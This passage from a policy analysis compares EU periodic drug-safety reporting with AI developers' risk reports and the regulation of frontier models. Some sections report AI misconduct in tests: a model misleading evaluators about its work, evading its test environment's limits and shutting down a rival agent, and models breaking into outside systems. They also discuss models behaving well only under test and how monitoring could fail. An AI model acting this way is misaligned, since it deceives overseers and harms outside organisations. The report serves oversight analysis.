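Much of that effort goes into producing the document. In a large report under the old rules, retrieving the cases from the company's database and tabulating them was often the slowest step. When this ran late, the doctors had less time before the deadline to interpret the cases, which was the most valuable part of the work.

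The reports also had quality problems. In two-thirds of the assessments, assessors asked for missing information, a different presentation or the correction of errors, such as a table that didn't match the text. Ebbers and colleagues take this as a sign that assessors check the data thoroughly, but it could equally mean that they spend much of their time proofreading. The study didn't examine whether any of these corrections led to action on a medicine, so it can't show which explanation is right.

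Assessors also kept adding concerns and seldom removed them. Ebbers and colleagues warn that this could eventually produce large volumes of material for review with no real safety problem behind it, citing a submission to the European Commission by I. R. Edwards of the World Health Organization's drug-monitoring centre in Uppsala. Each concern probably gets less attention when 34 are under close watch than when five are.

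The most serious criticism is that periodic reports arrive late. EMA and the national authorities produced 14,555 statistical screening reports from EudraVigilance in 2025, covering 2,799 substances. More than half of the reports were monthly, and every substance on the list was screened at least once every six months. A company's periodic report may come only every three or even ten years. The study by Alvarez and colleagues, which attributed 64% of first detections to periodic reports, is also EMA's evidence that statistical analysis of pooled cases detects safety issues in good time.

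When speed mattered, regulators didn't wait for the normal schedule. For the COVID-19 vaccines, they screened some reactions in near real time and required manufacturers to send monthly safety summaries for at least the first six months. EMA counted 56 such summaries by the end of 2022. In that period, regulators identified a very rare combination of blood clots and low platelet counts with two of the vaccines. For one of them, Jcovden, the review began with a case in the United States, before anyone in the EU had received the vaccine. That supports monitoring reactions in near real time, although regulators evidently found regular summaries useful too, since they asked for more of them.

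Ebbers and colleagues write that if assessing the reports never led to regulatory action, one could ask whether the reports were the most effective instrument for the job. Their figures show plenty of action on newer products and much less on older ones, so this objection is strongest for old medicines and for generic copies, which the EU has already exempted.

### What the reports may do anyway

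The main argument for a scheduled report is that it forces somebody to look at the whole record. Screening software compares how often a reaction appears with one medicine and with others. It is good at finding unusual pairings, but it doesn't account for how many people took the medicine, what the trials showed or whether the benefit has changed. In the migraine example, the excess of liver failure became clear only when somebody added up the cases from both periods and compared the total with exposure.

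The Dutch figures give this reply some support. In 69 cases the assessors asked for such a review of all the data on one suspected harm. The reports also contributed to a high share of the less urgent label changes, which fits because a periodic review should have an advantage over an alert when evidence accumulates slowly. But the argument is weaker when the company has no new data.

A second reply is that the reports create a record. The 2021 study of 40 drugs took its estimates of patient exposure from confidential periodic reports in the Dutch regulator's files. *The eTRANSAFE Project on Translational Safety Assessment through Integrative Knowledge Management* describes a searchable database that the project built from its drug-company partners' reports. Users can look up how many times each adverse effect appeared with a medicine in a given period, and rank and download the results.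 A case database can provide some of this information, but it doesn't usually include how many people took the medicine.

The reports aren't public, which limits their value. Ebbers and colleagues point out that this makes it hard for outsiders to judge what the reports contribute, and they ask for wider access. Publishing the reports would probably also make companies more careful about what they wrote, for better or worse.

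The reports also keep the company and the regulator talking. Only 5 of the 70 assessments in the Dutch study ended without a request or commitment. Ebbers and colleagues call the reports a vehicle for regulatory dialogue, but say it is hard to determine how much this adds to the safe use of medicines. Some of this dialogue must be useful. *Signal management and risk minimization strategy*, a case study of a cancer medicine, notes that a company can supply further data on a signal through the joint assessment of its periodic reports as well as through the signal procedure. A regulator with a question for a company therefore has a fixed date by which it can expect an answer.

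Deterrence is the hardest reply to test. A company that knows it will have to show cumulative figures to an assessor has a reason to look for problems beforehand, so that it isn't caught with an unexplained cluster of deaths. If this works, a dull report may mean the company dealt with its problems early, and counting label changes would miss that benefit. But companies also look for harms because they fear lawsuits and the 15-day rule, so the periodic report may add little. Neither the Dutch study nor EMA's counts can separate these motives.

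One EU example suggests that requiring companies to report signals can produce very little. From February 2018, companies could send regulators a separate notice when they confirmed a signal themselves, in connection with a pilot in which they monitored EudraVigilance for selected substances. By December 2025, regulators had received 61 notices, according to EMA. They considered 13 valid and confirmed one. Companies may have preferred other ways to raise a concern, including the periodic report. But the separate notices were of almost no use, and the EU has now abolished the duty.

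### Reforms that thin out reporting

The EU has responded to the paperwork criticism mostly by shortening the reports and requiring fewer companies to write them. Its 2010 legislation removed the case lists that had made up most of the pages in the Dutch sample. The generics exemption, the statistical tool for setting intervals and the April 2026 guidance were also meant to save work.

The number of assessments has changed little, though. PRAC completed 911 in 2021, 860 in 2022, 846 in 2023, 913 in 2024 and 906 in 2025. The exemptions and longer intervals seem to have kept the total from growing as new medicines came onto the market. The deferred entries are now coming up for review, so the total looks unlikely to fall in the next few years.

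The July 2025 regulation on drug monitoring ended the separate signal notices but requires companies to report more about their precautions. This is probably a better use of effort. Periodic reports are a poor way to raise an alarm, but they are suited to checking whether doctors follow a warning, because that takes a year or more of data.

According to EMA's *Annual activity report 2025* (2026), the EU has agreed on a broader reform of its medicines law, which will bring significant changes to several areas of the agency's work. EMA sees the reform as a chance to become "more agile and efficient", but that hope is for the agency as a whole and doesn't commit anyone to fewer or shorter periodic reports.

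## What do AI developers' own recurring risk reports contain?

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes Risk Reports that are probably the closest voluntary equivalent to periodic drug reports. In February 2026 it promised to publish one every three to six months, and it has published two, in February and August 2026. The promise is part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, and is separate from the reports that some laws now require. No regulator assesses Risk Reports, and Anthropic can change the rules it follows in producing them.

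### Trial versions

Anthropic tried the format before making the promise. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) assessed the models that the company had deployed by summer 2025. They asked whether a misaligned model, meaning one that pursues goals its developer did not intend, could contribute substantially to a later catastrophe by acting on its own. They concluded that the risk was very low but "not fully negligible". They also released two reviews of their work, one by colleagues and one by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities.

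In February 2026, Anthropic reached almost the same conclusion about a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic (2026) explained in its log of policy changes that it wrote this second document because it was finding it harder to rule out that its models had crossed its threshold for automating AI research, and the judgement had become "more subjective than we would like".

The company's original 2023 policy called for comprehensive tests of its models every three months. In October 2024 the company extended this to six months, because the shorter interval had pushed its teams to prioritize frequent testing over thorough testing. EU drug regulators lengthened some intervals for a similar reason.

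### What Anthropic promises to report

The August report followed version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July 2026. Each report has a coverage date, which works like a data lock point and can be no more than 30 days before publication. The report covers every model publicly available on that date, as well as models that only Anthropic's staff use if the company decides that their risks from misalignment or automated research significantly exceed those of the models in an earlier report. A drug company writes one report for each active substance, whereas Anthropic writes one for its whole range of models and may analyse similar models together.

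Anthropic publishes a risk analysis before its next scheduled report if it releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed in public. If an internal model poses significantly greater risks, Anthropic has 30 days from recognising them to publish an analysis. This resembles the urgent channel for medicines, except that a new ability triggers the analysis rather than a harm.

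The policy requires each report to contain:

- the threat models, meaning the specific ways in which a model might cause a catastrophe;
- test results and other evidence about what each model can do and how it behaves;
- the precautions in place on the coverage date, and how well they work;
- the risk that remains under each threat model, and the overall risk;
- an explanation of whether the benefits justify the risks, and why;
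- changes in precautions since the last report, including temporary lapses;
- decisions to use new models internally between reports, and any safety goals the company missed.

Anthropic has to weigh benefits, as drug companies have had to since 2012. But its policy covers this in one sentence, without requiring the company to name the key benefits or describe its method. The policy calls for a fuller analysis only if Anthropic concludes that industry-wide risk is high and justifies going ahead partly by arguing that its own models add little to that risk.

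Anthropic also describes benefits in a separate yearly document. In its first Public Benefit Report, Anthropic (2026) writes that security teams used Claude to find more than 33,000 serious flaws in widely used software. A reader can't tell how many of these flaws the teams would have found with other tools.

### Who approves the report and who can read it

Experts at Anthropic draft the report and collect comments from colleagues and usually from trusted outsiders. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development and deployment should continue. They share their decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees that helps choose the board. The board and the trust need to approve the report only if it relies heavily on the argument about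 adding little risk.

The company may remove material from the public version for legal reasons, to protect trade secrets or privacy, or because someone could use it to cause harm. It has to disclose each removal and try to give a brief reason. At least 200 employees receive the complete report.

The public can read more of a Risk Report than of a periodic drug report, which EMA does not routinely publish. But EU assessors receive the drug report by law, while Anthropic decides in most cases whether an outsider sees the full Risk Report.

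A full external review is compulsory if the Trust requests one, or if the report covers a "highly capable" model and its public version leaves out so much that readers could not judge the conclusions. "Highly capable" means that the model has crossed Anthropic's threshold for automated research. Both judgements come from within the company's governance, so the models most in need of outside review could miss it if Anthropic underestimated them.

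### Four revisions in five months

Anthropic has revised the policy often since version 3.0 introduced the Risk Reports on 24 February 2026.

| Version | Date in 2026 | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | 2 April | Clearer threshold for automated research; new wording on internal feedback; a statement that Anthropic may pause development whenever it thinks fit |
| 3.2 | 29 April | The Trust can request external reviews and must approve the reviewers |
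| 3.3 | 26 May | New threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons; refined rules for analyses between reports |
| 3.4 | 8 July | Automated-research threshold revised again; coverage date added; Anthropic must disclose removals; fewer staff have to receive the complete report; several reviewers can divide the work |

Some of these changes strengthened outside scrutiny, but others loosened the requirements. In February, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) promised comments from "separate internal reviewers", but the July version promises only comprehensive internal feedback. In February, any of the four threat models could also bring an internal model into the report, but by July chemical or biological risks alone were no longer enough.

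The automated-research threshold matters most because it also helps determine when external review is compulsory. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic also counts the threshold as crossed if AI progress doubles in speed, automation is a plausible main cause, and the trend seems likely to accelerate further.

To illustrate the doubling, Anthropic supposes that in a normal year developers use three times as much computing power and make their algorithms three times as efficient, which multiplies the effective scale of AI training by $3 \times 3 = 9$. At double speed, two such years of progress would fit into one, multiplying the effective scale by $9^2 = 81$.

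The July revision made explicit that this test concerns the overall pace of progress. If automation doubled the speed of research while other causes halved it, the overall pace would stay the same, and the model would not have crossed the threshold on this test. Anthropic reasons that such a trend might continue without the runaway acceleration it worries about. That is a defensible reading of the danger, but the revision took effect a week before the coverage date of the report that applied it. Anthropic describes its changes in the August report's introduction, but the policy does not require it to also give the result under the old definition, whereas a drug company that changes its exposure method must give results under both the old and new methods.

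### The February and August reports

Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) made claims about Opus 4.6 and less capable models. The August *Risk Report* (2026) concentrates on two newer models, Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased one called Model 2. It has a coverage date of 15 July and was published on 14 August, the last of the 30 days the company had to publish it. Claude Opus 5 was released between those dates, so the report did not have to cover it. At this pace, the third report would be due between mid-November 2026 and mid-February 2027.

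A drug company gets 70 or 90 days for its report, but the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that even a month now seems like a long time.

Both reports use four threat models. The table shows how the ratings changed, according to a security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), except where the sources disagree:

| Threat model | What Anthropic is worried about | Change from February to August |
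|---|---|---|
| Known types of chemical and biological weapon | A model significantly helps people with basic technical training to make them | Rose, but no higher than "low" |
| New types of chemical and biological weapon | A model replaces the rare experts a well-funded team would need | No change |
| Misalignment | A model with wide access commits sabotage that makes a later catastrophe more likely | "Very low" to "low" |
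| Automated research | Models replace researchers or greatly speed up AI progress | "Low" in August; sources disagree about February |

The blogger writes that the rating for automated research stayed at "low", while METR describes the February conclusion as "very low". METR reviewed that section in detail, so its account is probably more accurate. If so, three of the four ratings rose. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that Claude now writes most of the code that Anthropic adds to its products. Anthropic considers its research significantly faster as a result, though not yet twice as fast. It is also less sure of its "low" rating than before, because its models now score close to the maximum on its best tests.

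### How Anthropic argues that the misalignment risk is low

The misalignment section of the August report contains eight claims. Anthropic argues that its models probably can't do much serious harm in secret, that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that precautions such as monitoring and code review would probably prevent milder misalignment from causing a catastrophe.

The weakest link is a model with severe misalignment that affects all its behaviour and that nobody has noticed. For this case, Anthropic claims only that its precautions are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. The conclusion therefore depends heavily on the claim that no such model exists. Anthropic supports that claim with four kinds of evidence:

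- Earlier models did not turn out this way.
- Researchers who set out to produce misaligned models through training gained experience of how easily it happens.
- The training of the current models makes this outcome somewhat unlikely.
- Tests of the models' behaviour found no sign of it.

Several moderately strong reasons can together support a conclusion of "very unlikely", but only if they would not all fail at once. If a model could tell when it was being tested and behaved well only then, both the tests and the good record of earlier models would be less reassuring. Anthropic lists this possibility among the section's limitations. Claude also reviews the assessment in this section, but it is not an independent reviewer.

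Anthropic raised the rating because of Mythos 5's behaviour in tests, according to ITmedia's *Anthropic Raises Its Frontier AI Risk Rating by One Level* (2026, in Japanese). The model sometimes misled users or evaluators about the quality of its work and tried to get around the limits of its test environment. When several Claude agents shared a workspace and competed for resources, it shut down a rival. Testers had designed these extreme conditions to bring out bad behaviour, so the results can't show how often a customer would see anything similar.

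### Exposure and the record since the start

Anthropic's policy doesn't require the paired interval and cumulative counts of a drug report. The company has to explain what changed, and its argument about misalignment uses experience with earlier models, but there is no running count of harmful events, partly because the product keeps changing. The August report is mainly about models that did not exist when Anthropic wrote the February one, whereas ten years of data on a tablet concern the same substance.

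The policy doesn't require exposure figures either, but the August report contains one. Anthropic uses automatic filters, called classifiers, to stop its models from helping anyone make biological weapons. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters did not run on conversations with the contractors who give feedback on its models. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, about 50,000 people had this unfiltered access and produced around 133 million exchanges, or roughly 2,700 each.

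The gap had begun before the February report, so Anthropic had rated the risk without knowing about it. Anthropic later revised the rating, which is the purpose of a cumulative review. But exposure doesn't measure harm, so a reader would also need to know how many of the exchanges concerned weapons. Anthropic also seems to have first told the public about the gap in its scheduled report, roughly four months after the filters came on. The drug rules forbid waiting for a scheduled report to disclose a significant safety problem.

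### Break-ins during tests

Anthropic disclosed its most serious known incidents of 2026 in posts separate from its risk reports. On 30 July it reported three cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computer systems. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported another case. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes it as a series of unauthorised actions that Mythos 5 took on the live internet during a test in which the institute had deliberately given the model internet access.

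In September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth case of its own. All four happened during cybersecurity tests that the same outside partner built. The testers told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error connected it to the real internet. The models were also running without their usual cyber safeguards, as is normal in such tests.

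The number of cases found depends on who searches and which transcripts they search. Anthropic found the first three by searching about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it thought Claude might have reached the internet. In August, while collecting material for METR, the company noticed that this search had missed a set of transcripts. Those transcripts contained the fourth break-in, which an early version of Opus 4.6 carried out in January 2026. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million (1.9%) that the scan flagged. This search found the same four cases and no others of similar severity.

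This scan is much closer to a drug company's signal detection than anything the policy requires is. But nobody knows what share of real cases it would catch, just as nobody knows what share of liver failures doctors report. The 481 million transcripts also include many in which a break-in was impossible, so four in 481 million is not a meaningful rate of harm.

According to a letter from members of Congress, published by Rep. Casar's office, Anthropic began its transcript review on 23 July, eight days after the coverage date of the August report. The policy allows a Risk Report to include later information but does not guarantee that this information will be complete. A drug company would have to include a significant late discovery like this in part 14 of its periodic benefit-risk report.

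The January break-in happened before the February report, but Anthropic judged Opus 4.6 without taking it into account. Under the drug rules, the company would add the case to the cumulative record and reconsider its earlier conclusion. Anthropic's policy requires it to report noteworthy lapses in its precautions, which might cover a misconfigured test, but the policy has no equivalent of the tables of harmful events in part 6 of the drug report.

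### What outside reviewers found

METR has reviewed parts of both Risk Reports, as well as the earlier document on Opus 4.6. METR (2026) reviewed that document's February version and its March revision, and recommended that readers use its review of the original. That review let readers see what the company had written before it made changes.

In May, METR (2026) reviewed the February Risk Report's section on automated research and concluded that the report did not adequately support its "very low" rating. One problem was a survey on how people used the models. METR found that it provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size, the framing of its questions and how finely they distinguished between answers. METR's earlier research had also shown that people struggle to answer similar surveys accurately.

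METR's review was already partly out of date when it appeared. It did not cover Anthropic's separate *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published a month earlier, which analyzed a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview.

METR was more positive about the same section of the August report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models in use on 15 July was low. But METR thinks it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. This doubt about Anthropic's view of how close its models were to danger would matter more for the next report than for this one.

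That review came out on 5 November, 113 days after the coverage date. An EU assessment of a yearly drug report normally takes longer, about 190 days from the lock point to PRAC's recommendation if the company uses the full 70 days it has to submit the report. But delay matters more for AI, because a developer may release a stronger model in half that time, while a tablet stays the same.

The terms of access also varied. For the November review, Anthropic gave METR a private version of the report and extensive other data. Anthropic could remove non-public information from the review, but METR could disclose that it had done so. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), METR had only the internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. Anthropic removed nothing, and METR did not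 change its conclusions. Still, a drug regulator would not accept such a veto, and the policy does not allow one in a full external review, where the reviewer only has to protect confidential information. METR expects different terms in future.

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research institute, considers the Risk Reports valuable for transparency but still largely self-reported. METR's work has reduced that problem for the sections it reviewed, but the company still assigns the reports' ratings, and METR cannot change them.

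### The lost commitment to stop

Under its earlier policy, Anthropic committed to precautions that would reduce the risk of its own models to an acceptable level, whatever other developers did. Version 3.0, which introduced the Risk Reports, removed that commitment. It separates what the company will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following" the recommendations unilaterally.

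Anthropic argues that the total risk depends on all developers. It says that if one company stopped while the others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the company that stopped could no longer do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic hopes that public goals and regular reports will still force it to do difficult safety work. It still promises to delay in some situations, such as when it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one.

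Critics see this as a broken promise. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many people had relied on the earlier commitments when making important decisions, and that the new policy is "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". Nathan Calvin also includes the change in a list of objections, which Mowshowitz reproduces in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Anthropic may be right about what a company should do when its competitors won't stop, but its argument does not address the complaint that people had relied on the promise.

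The change also weakens the reports. A periodic drug report can lead to a binding suspension, but under Anthropic's policy, a finding that industry-wide risk is high does not by itself stop anything. It leads to more explanation, and to approval by the board and the Trust if the company argues that its own share of that risk is small. Two or three ratings rose in August, but the policy doesn't state a rating at which Anthropic would have to withdraw a model.

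### OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Other large developers do not seem to have promised anything similar. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI mostly publish safety information when they release a model or after something has gone wrong. For example, OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August 2026 after its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. The members of Congress who wrote to Anthropic asked the company for a similarly detailed report. Such a report can be very detailed about one event, but nobody has to write one in a year without an incident.

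An outside organization, METR, wrote the *Frontier Risk Report* (2026), which covers the risk that AI agents inside the companies that build them could start operating outside their developers' control. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, but xAI did not. METR assessed the companies over the same period, from 16 February to 16 March 2026, much as EU assessors review every company's reports on a substance together. However, this was a pilot, and the companies took part voluntarily.

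## Which recurring safety reports do laws and codes require of frontier AI developers?

Anthropic publishes its Risk Reports by choice and can change the rules for them. Since 2025, lawmakers in Europe and the United States have begun to require safety reports from frontier developers. The European Union has come closest to requiring scheduled reports on models the public already uses.

### The EU code of practice

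The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, sets extra duties for companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", roughly meaning dangers that come with the most advanced capabilities and could spread widely across the EU. These companies must test their models, assess and reduce the risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. The schedule for reviewing a model after release comes from a code of practice, not from the Act itself. Independent experts drafted the code for the European Commission, which published it in July 2025.

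Signing the code is voluntary. Companies that sign have a recognised way to show that they obey the Act, while others have to show this by other means. Microsoft signed, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and Google committed to the code, according to MLex's *Microsoft commits to EU's code of practice for AI models* (2025). Meta refused. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* contains the rules on catastrophic risks. Its chairs assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to follow it.

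The main document is the Model Report, which a signatory sends to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. It's due by the time the model goes on the market, though the AI Office can accept a shorter interim version and wait up to 15 business days for the rest. The report has to contain:

- a description of the model, its versions, how people have used it and how the company expects them to use it;
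- a detailed justification of why its risks are acceptable, including the safety margin;
- the foreseeable conditions under which that justification "would no longer hold";
- test results, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test;
- the precautions against misuse and theft, and the limits of the safety measures;
- any available reports from outside evaluators;
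- a high-level account of how the company plans to develop the model over the next six months.

The third item has no real counterpart in the drug report, because the migraine drug's maker never had to state in advance how many cases of liver failure would change its assessment. An AI developer that has named such conditions can't explain them away as easily later, although it could choose conditions that are unlikely to arise.

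The developer also decides what "acceptable" means. It sets risk tiers for each danger, defined mostly by what a model can do, and at least one tier must be one the model has not reached. Under Measure 4.2, signatories "will only proceed" with developing, selling or using a model if they judge its risks acceptable by these criteria. Otherwise they must add precautions and reassess, and restrict or withdraw the model where necessary. Anthropic removed a similar commitment from its own policy in February 2026, but it is still bound by this one as long as it adheres to the code.

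### When the Model Report needs an update

Measure 7.6 contains two separate duties. One depends on events and the other on the calendar.

Signatories have to update the report if they have "reasonable grounds to believe" that their justification "has been materially undermined". The code gives five examples:

- one of the conditions they named in advance has come about;
- the model's abilities or tendencies have changed materially, for example through more training or new tools;
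- people use it, or build it into other products, in a materially different way;
- a serious incident or near miss has involved it or a similar model;
- new evidence suggests that the original tests were misleading.

They must finish the update "within a reasonable amount of time", for which the code gives no number of days. But if the company itself causes the change, it must finish the new assessment and the update before it releases the changed model. In either case, the AI Office gets access within five business days of the company approving the update.

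The calendar duty applies to models that are "amongst their respective most capable models available on the market". For these, signatories owe the AI Office "an updated Model Report at least every six months". They are exempt in three situations:

1. The model's capabilities, propensities (how it tends to behave) and affordances (such as its access to tools) have not changed since the last report.
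2. The company will release a more capable model in less than a month.
3. The model is similarly safe to, or safer than, a suitable reference model, such as one the company has already put through the full assessment.

These exemptions remove much of the duty. A material change triggers an update anyway, and an unchanged model is exempt, so scheduled updates mainly cover models that have changed in several small ways, none of which seemed material at the time. These updates are useful because a developer may adjust a model many times in six months, but their purpose is much narrower than that of a periodic drug report.

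Suppose a company releases a model on 1 January 2027 and makes only small adjustments to it. An updated report would be due by 1 July. If the company plans to release a stronger model on 20 July, it can skip the update, and after that date the older model may no longer count as one of its most capable. The company might then never write a second scheduled report on the older model, even if millions of people keep using it for another two years.

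A tablet would also qualify for the first exemption, because its chemistry never changes. Drug regulators still require reports on it because they keep learning about its effects. In the migraine example, three cases of liver failure did not look alarming until the company added them to three more. For an exempt model, the code sets no date for adding up such cases, so someone at the developer would have to notice the pattern and conclude that it undermined the original justification.

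The code requires a changelog that explains how and why the company changed the report, but it sets no data cut-off date and doesn't require interval and cumulative figures side by side. A reader can therefore follow changes in the company's argument more easily than changes in the evidence.

Signatories must also assess their safety framework, the document that describes how they manage risk, every 12 months from a model's release. They must do so sooner if they have reason to think that the framework, or their compliance with it, is failing. They must also record each time they broke the framework's rules and why.

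### Monitoring, and what the public sees

Between reports, Measure 3.5 commits signatories to "appropriate post-market monitoring". Its list of possible methods includes user feedback, anonymous reporting channels, payments to people who find flaws, and searches of public forums and known malicious software for signs of misuse. Signatories must take the list into account but need not use any particular method on it, so two companies could monitor similar models quite differently.

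The measure is more specific about access for outsiders. Signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model counts as similarly safe or safer. They must also show these evaluators the model's written reasoning, if it exists. The company's disclosure rules can't delay publication by more than 30 business days, except in exceptional cases. Jurkovic and colleagues had less favourable terms when they reviewed Anthropic's August report, since Anthropic could have blocked publication entirely.

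The AI Office receives the Model Report without redactions, unless a national security law requires them. Signatories publish a summary "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they can remove commercially sensitive material and anything that would weaken their safeguards. For medicines, the regulator publishes its conclusions and keeps the company's report private. Under the code, the company writes any public summary, and nobody has to publish the regulator's opinion.

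### Serious incidents

As with medicines, urgent news goes through a separate channel. The deadline depends on the harm and runs from the day the company becomes aware that its model was involved:

| What the model led to | Initial report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and theft of the model | 5 days |
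| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days |

Companies must report an incident whether their model was involved directly or indirectly. They must also report if they suspect "with reasonable likelihood" that their model caused the harm, a standard similar to the drug rule on suspected reactions. Until an incident is resolved, the company must send an update at least every four weeks. A final report with a root cause analysis is due within 60 days after the incident is resolved.

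A drug company has 15 days to report a death, so the AI rules set shorter deadlines for the worst cases. But a drug company usually learns which medicine was involved from the first report of a case, while an AI developer may find it much harder to learn that its model was involved. If someone used a chatbot to plan a cyberattack, the victim probably wouldn't know which model the attacker used, or that the attacker had used one at all.

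It is also unclear whether the duties cover unreleased models. In *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), an essay about unreleased models and the law on the Chinese business news site 虎嗅网, Zhang Ying points out that the AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research and development before they reach the market. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during internal testing, so on this reading the company may have had no duty under the Act to report the attack. The code, however, commits signatories to track and report incidents "along the entire model lifecycle", including development. A company that hasn't signed might argue that its duties start only at release, but a signatory would find that argument awkward.

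### The AI Office's powers and first requests

The code had little force behind it for its first year, until the Commission gained the power to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can now evaluate models itself, restrict access to them and fine their developers. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the percentage sets the limit for large developers, those with turnover above €500 million.

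The AI Office used its new powers within weeks, sending formal requests for information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the requests to 24 August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, the day Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, publicly confirmed them.

The Commission sent two sets of requests. One covered the safety and security of models, outside evaluations, and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks with the office. The Commission did not publish a list of recipients, but cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*, a Swiss agency report, names OpenAI and Anthropic.

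The requests partly fill a gap in the code, which doesn't require the AI Office to respond to a Model Report. The office can ask a company to explain weak evidence, fine it for a misleading answer, and run its own evaluation if the answer isn't good enough. A drug company knows that an assessor's comments will arrive by day 60, but the AI Office chooses when to use these powers, so an AI developer may hear nothing for years or receive a long list of questions the month after an incident.

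In September, when a journalist asked about OpenAI's agents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases the Commission can "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen (2026) writes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had never before publicly raised a recall in connection with specific incidents. If the developer had let people download the model, recalling it would be harder than recalling a medicine, because people would keep their copies.

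### Microsoft's objection to six-monthly reports

Earlier drafts of the code required more. *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act’s second draft*, a two-page comment from February 2025, objects to requiring companies to report every six months on whether their safety measures were adequate and whether they had followed them. According to the comment, these reports "are not risk-based" and would divert safety engineers and researchers into "producing redundant documentation". It asks the drafters to require updates only after major changes in a model's risk profile.

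The comment doesn't name an author. The German parliament's lobby register lists it as a submission that Microsoft's German subsidiary sent to the economy ministry on 10 February 2025 (Deutscher Bundestag, *Detailansicht des Registereintrags*, 2025).

Drug regulators allow longer intervals between reports on old medicines and exempt generics, which suggests that Microsoft had a point. A rule that treated a small update to an old model the same as the release of a much stronger one would repeat a mistake that drug regulators have spent years correcting.

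The objection is weak because a company that reports only after a major shift has to notice the shift first. Anthropic found its fourth break-in months after it happened, while collecting material for an outside reviewer. With a fixed reporting date, the company has to check even when nothing seems wrong, and Microsoft doesn't suggest another way to ensure that in its comment.

Microsoft sent a second comment in April 2025, *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*. By then the drafters had added an assessment due four weeks after a company told the Commission about a new model. Microsoft argued that in most cases training wouldn't be finished by that deadline, so the assessment would be "premature, incomplete, and misleading". It also wanted to drop reports on near misses. In an open letter, twelve industry associations called the third draft's reporting duties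 too cumbersome, according to Agence Europe's *Several European digital lobbies warn of administrative burden*.

Brundage writes in *Feedback on the Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that big companies could mostly comply with even the most intensive requirements, though he had other criticisms of the draft.

In the final text, the drafters moved the check on adequacy and compliance into the yearly framework assessment and tied most Model Report updates to events, as Microsoft had asked. They kept a six-monthly update only for each company's most capable models, with the three exemptions. Under the chapter's opening principles, signatories "need not duplicate assessments that are still appropriate". Near misses stayed in the text in a weaker form, as a reason to update the Model Report and as part of the background to an incident report. Microsoft signed the code that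 July.

This compromise is sensible in principle, since every signatory still has a deadline for its own most capable models but not for its others. But the drafters probably conceded too much with the first exemption. Microsoft complained about redundant paperwork, and a review of a year's evidence on an unchanged model isn't redundant if nobody has done one.

### California

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026 after the governor approved it on 29 September 2025. It applies to "frontier developers", which have trained or started to train a model using more than $10^{26}$ computing operations. Most of the reporting duties fall on large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. The catastrophic risks it covers are those of a single incident killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people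 or causing more than $1 billion in damage.

Large developers must publish a framework that explains how they handle such risks, and must review it every year. Every frontier developer must also publish a transparency report, similar to a system card, before it releases a new model or, in the words of an analysis for the California Legislature, "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model". According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), the report covers the model's intended uses and restrictions on use, and large developers must add the results of their risk assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

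The recurring report covers catastrophic risk from *internal* use of developers' models. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of this risk every three months, or on "another reasonable schedule" that they choose and report to the office in writing. Three months is the shortest interval in any of the regimes here, but the developer can propose a longer one.

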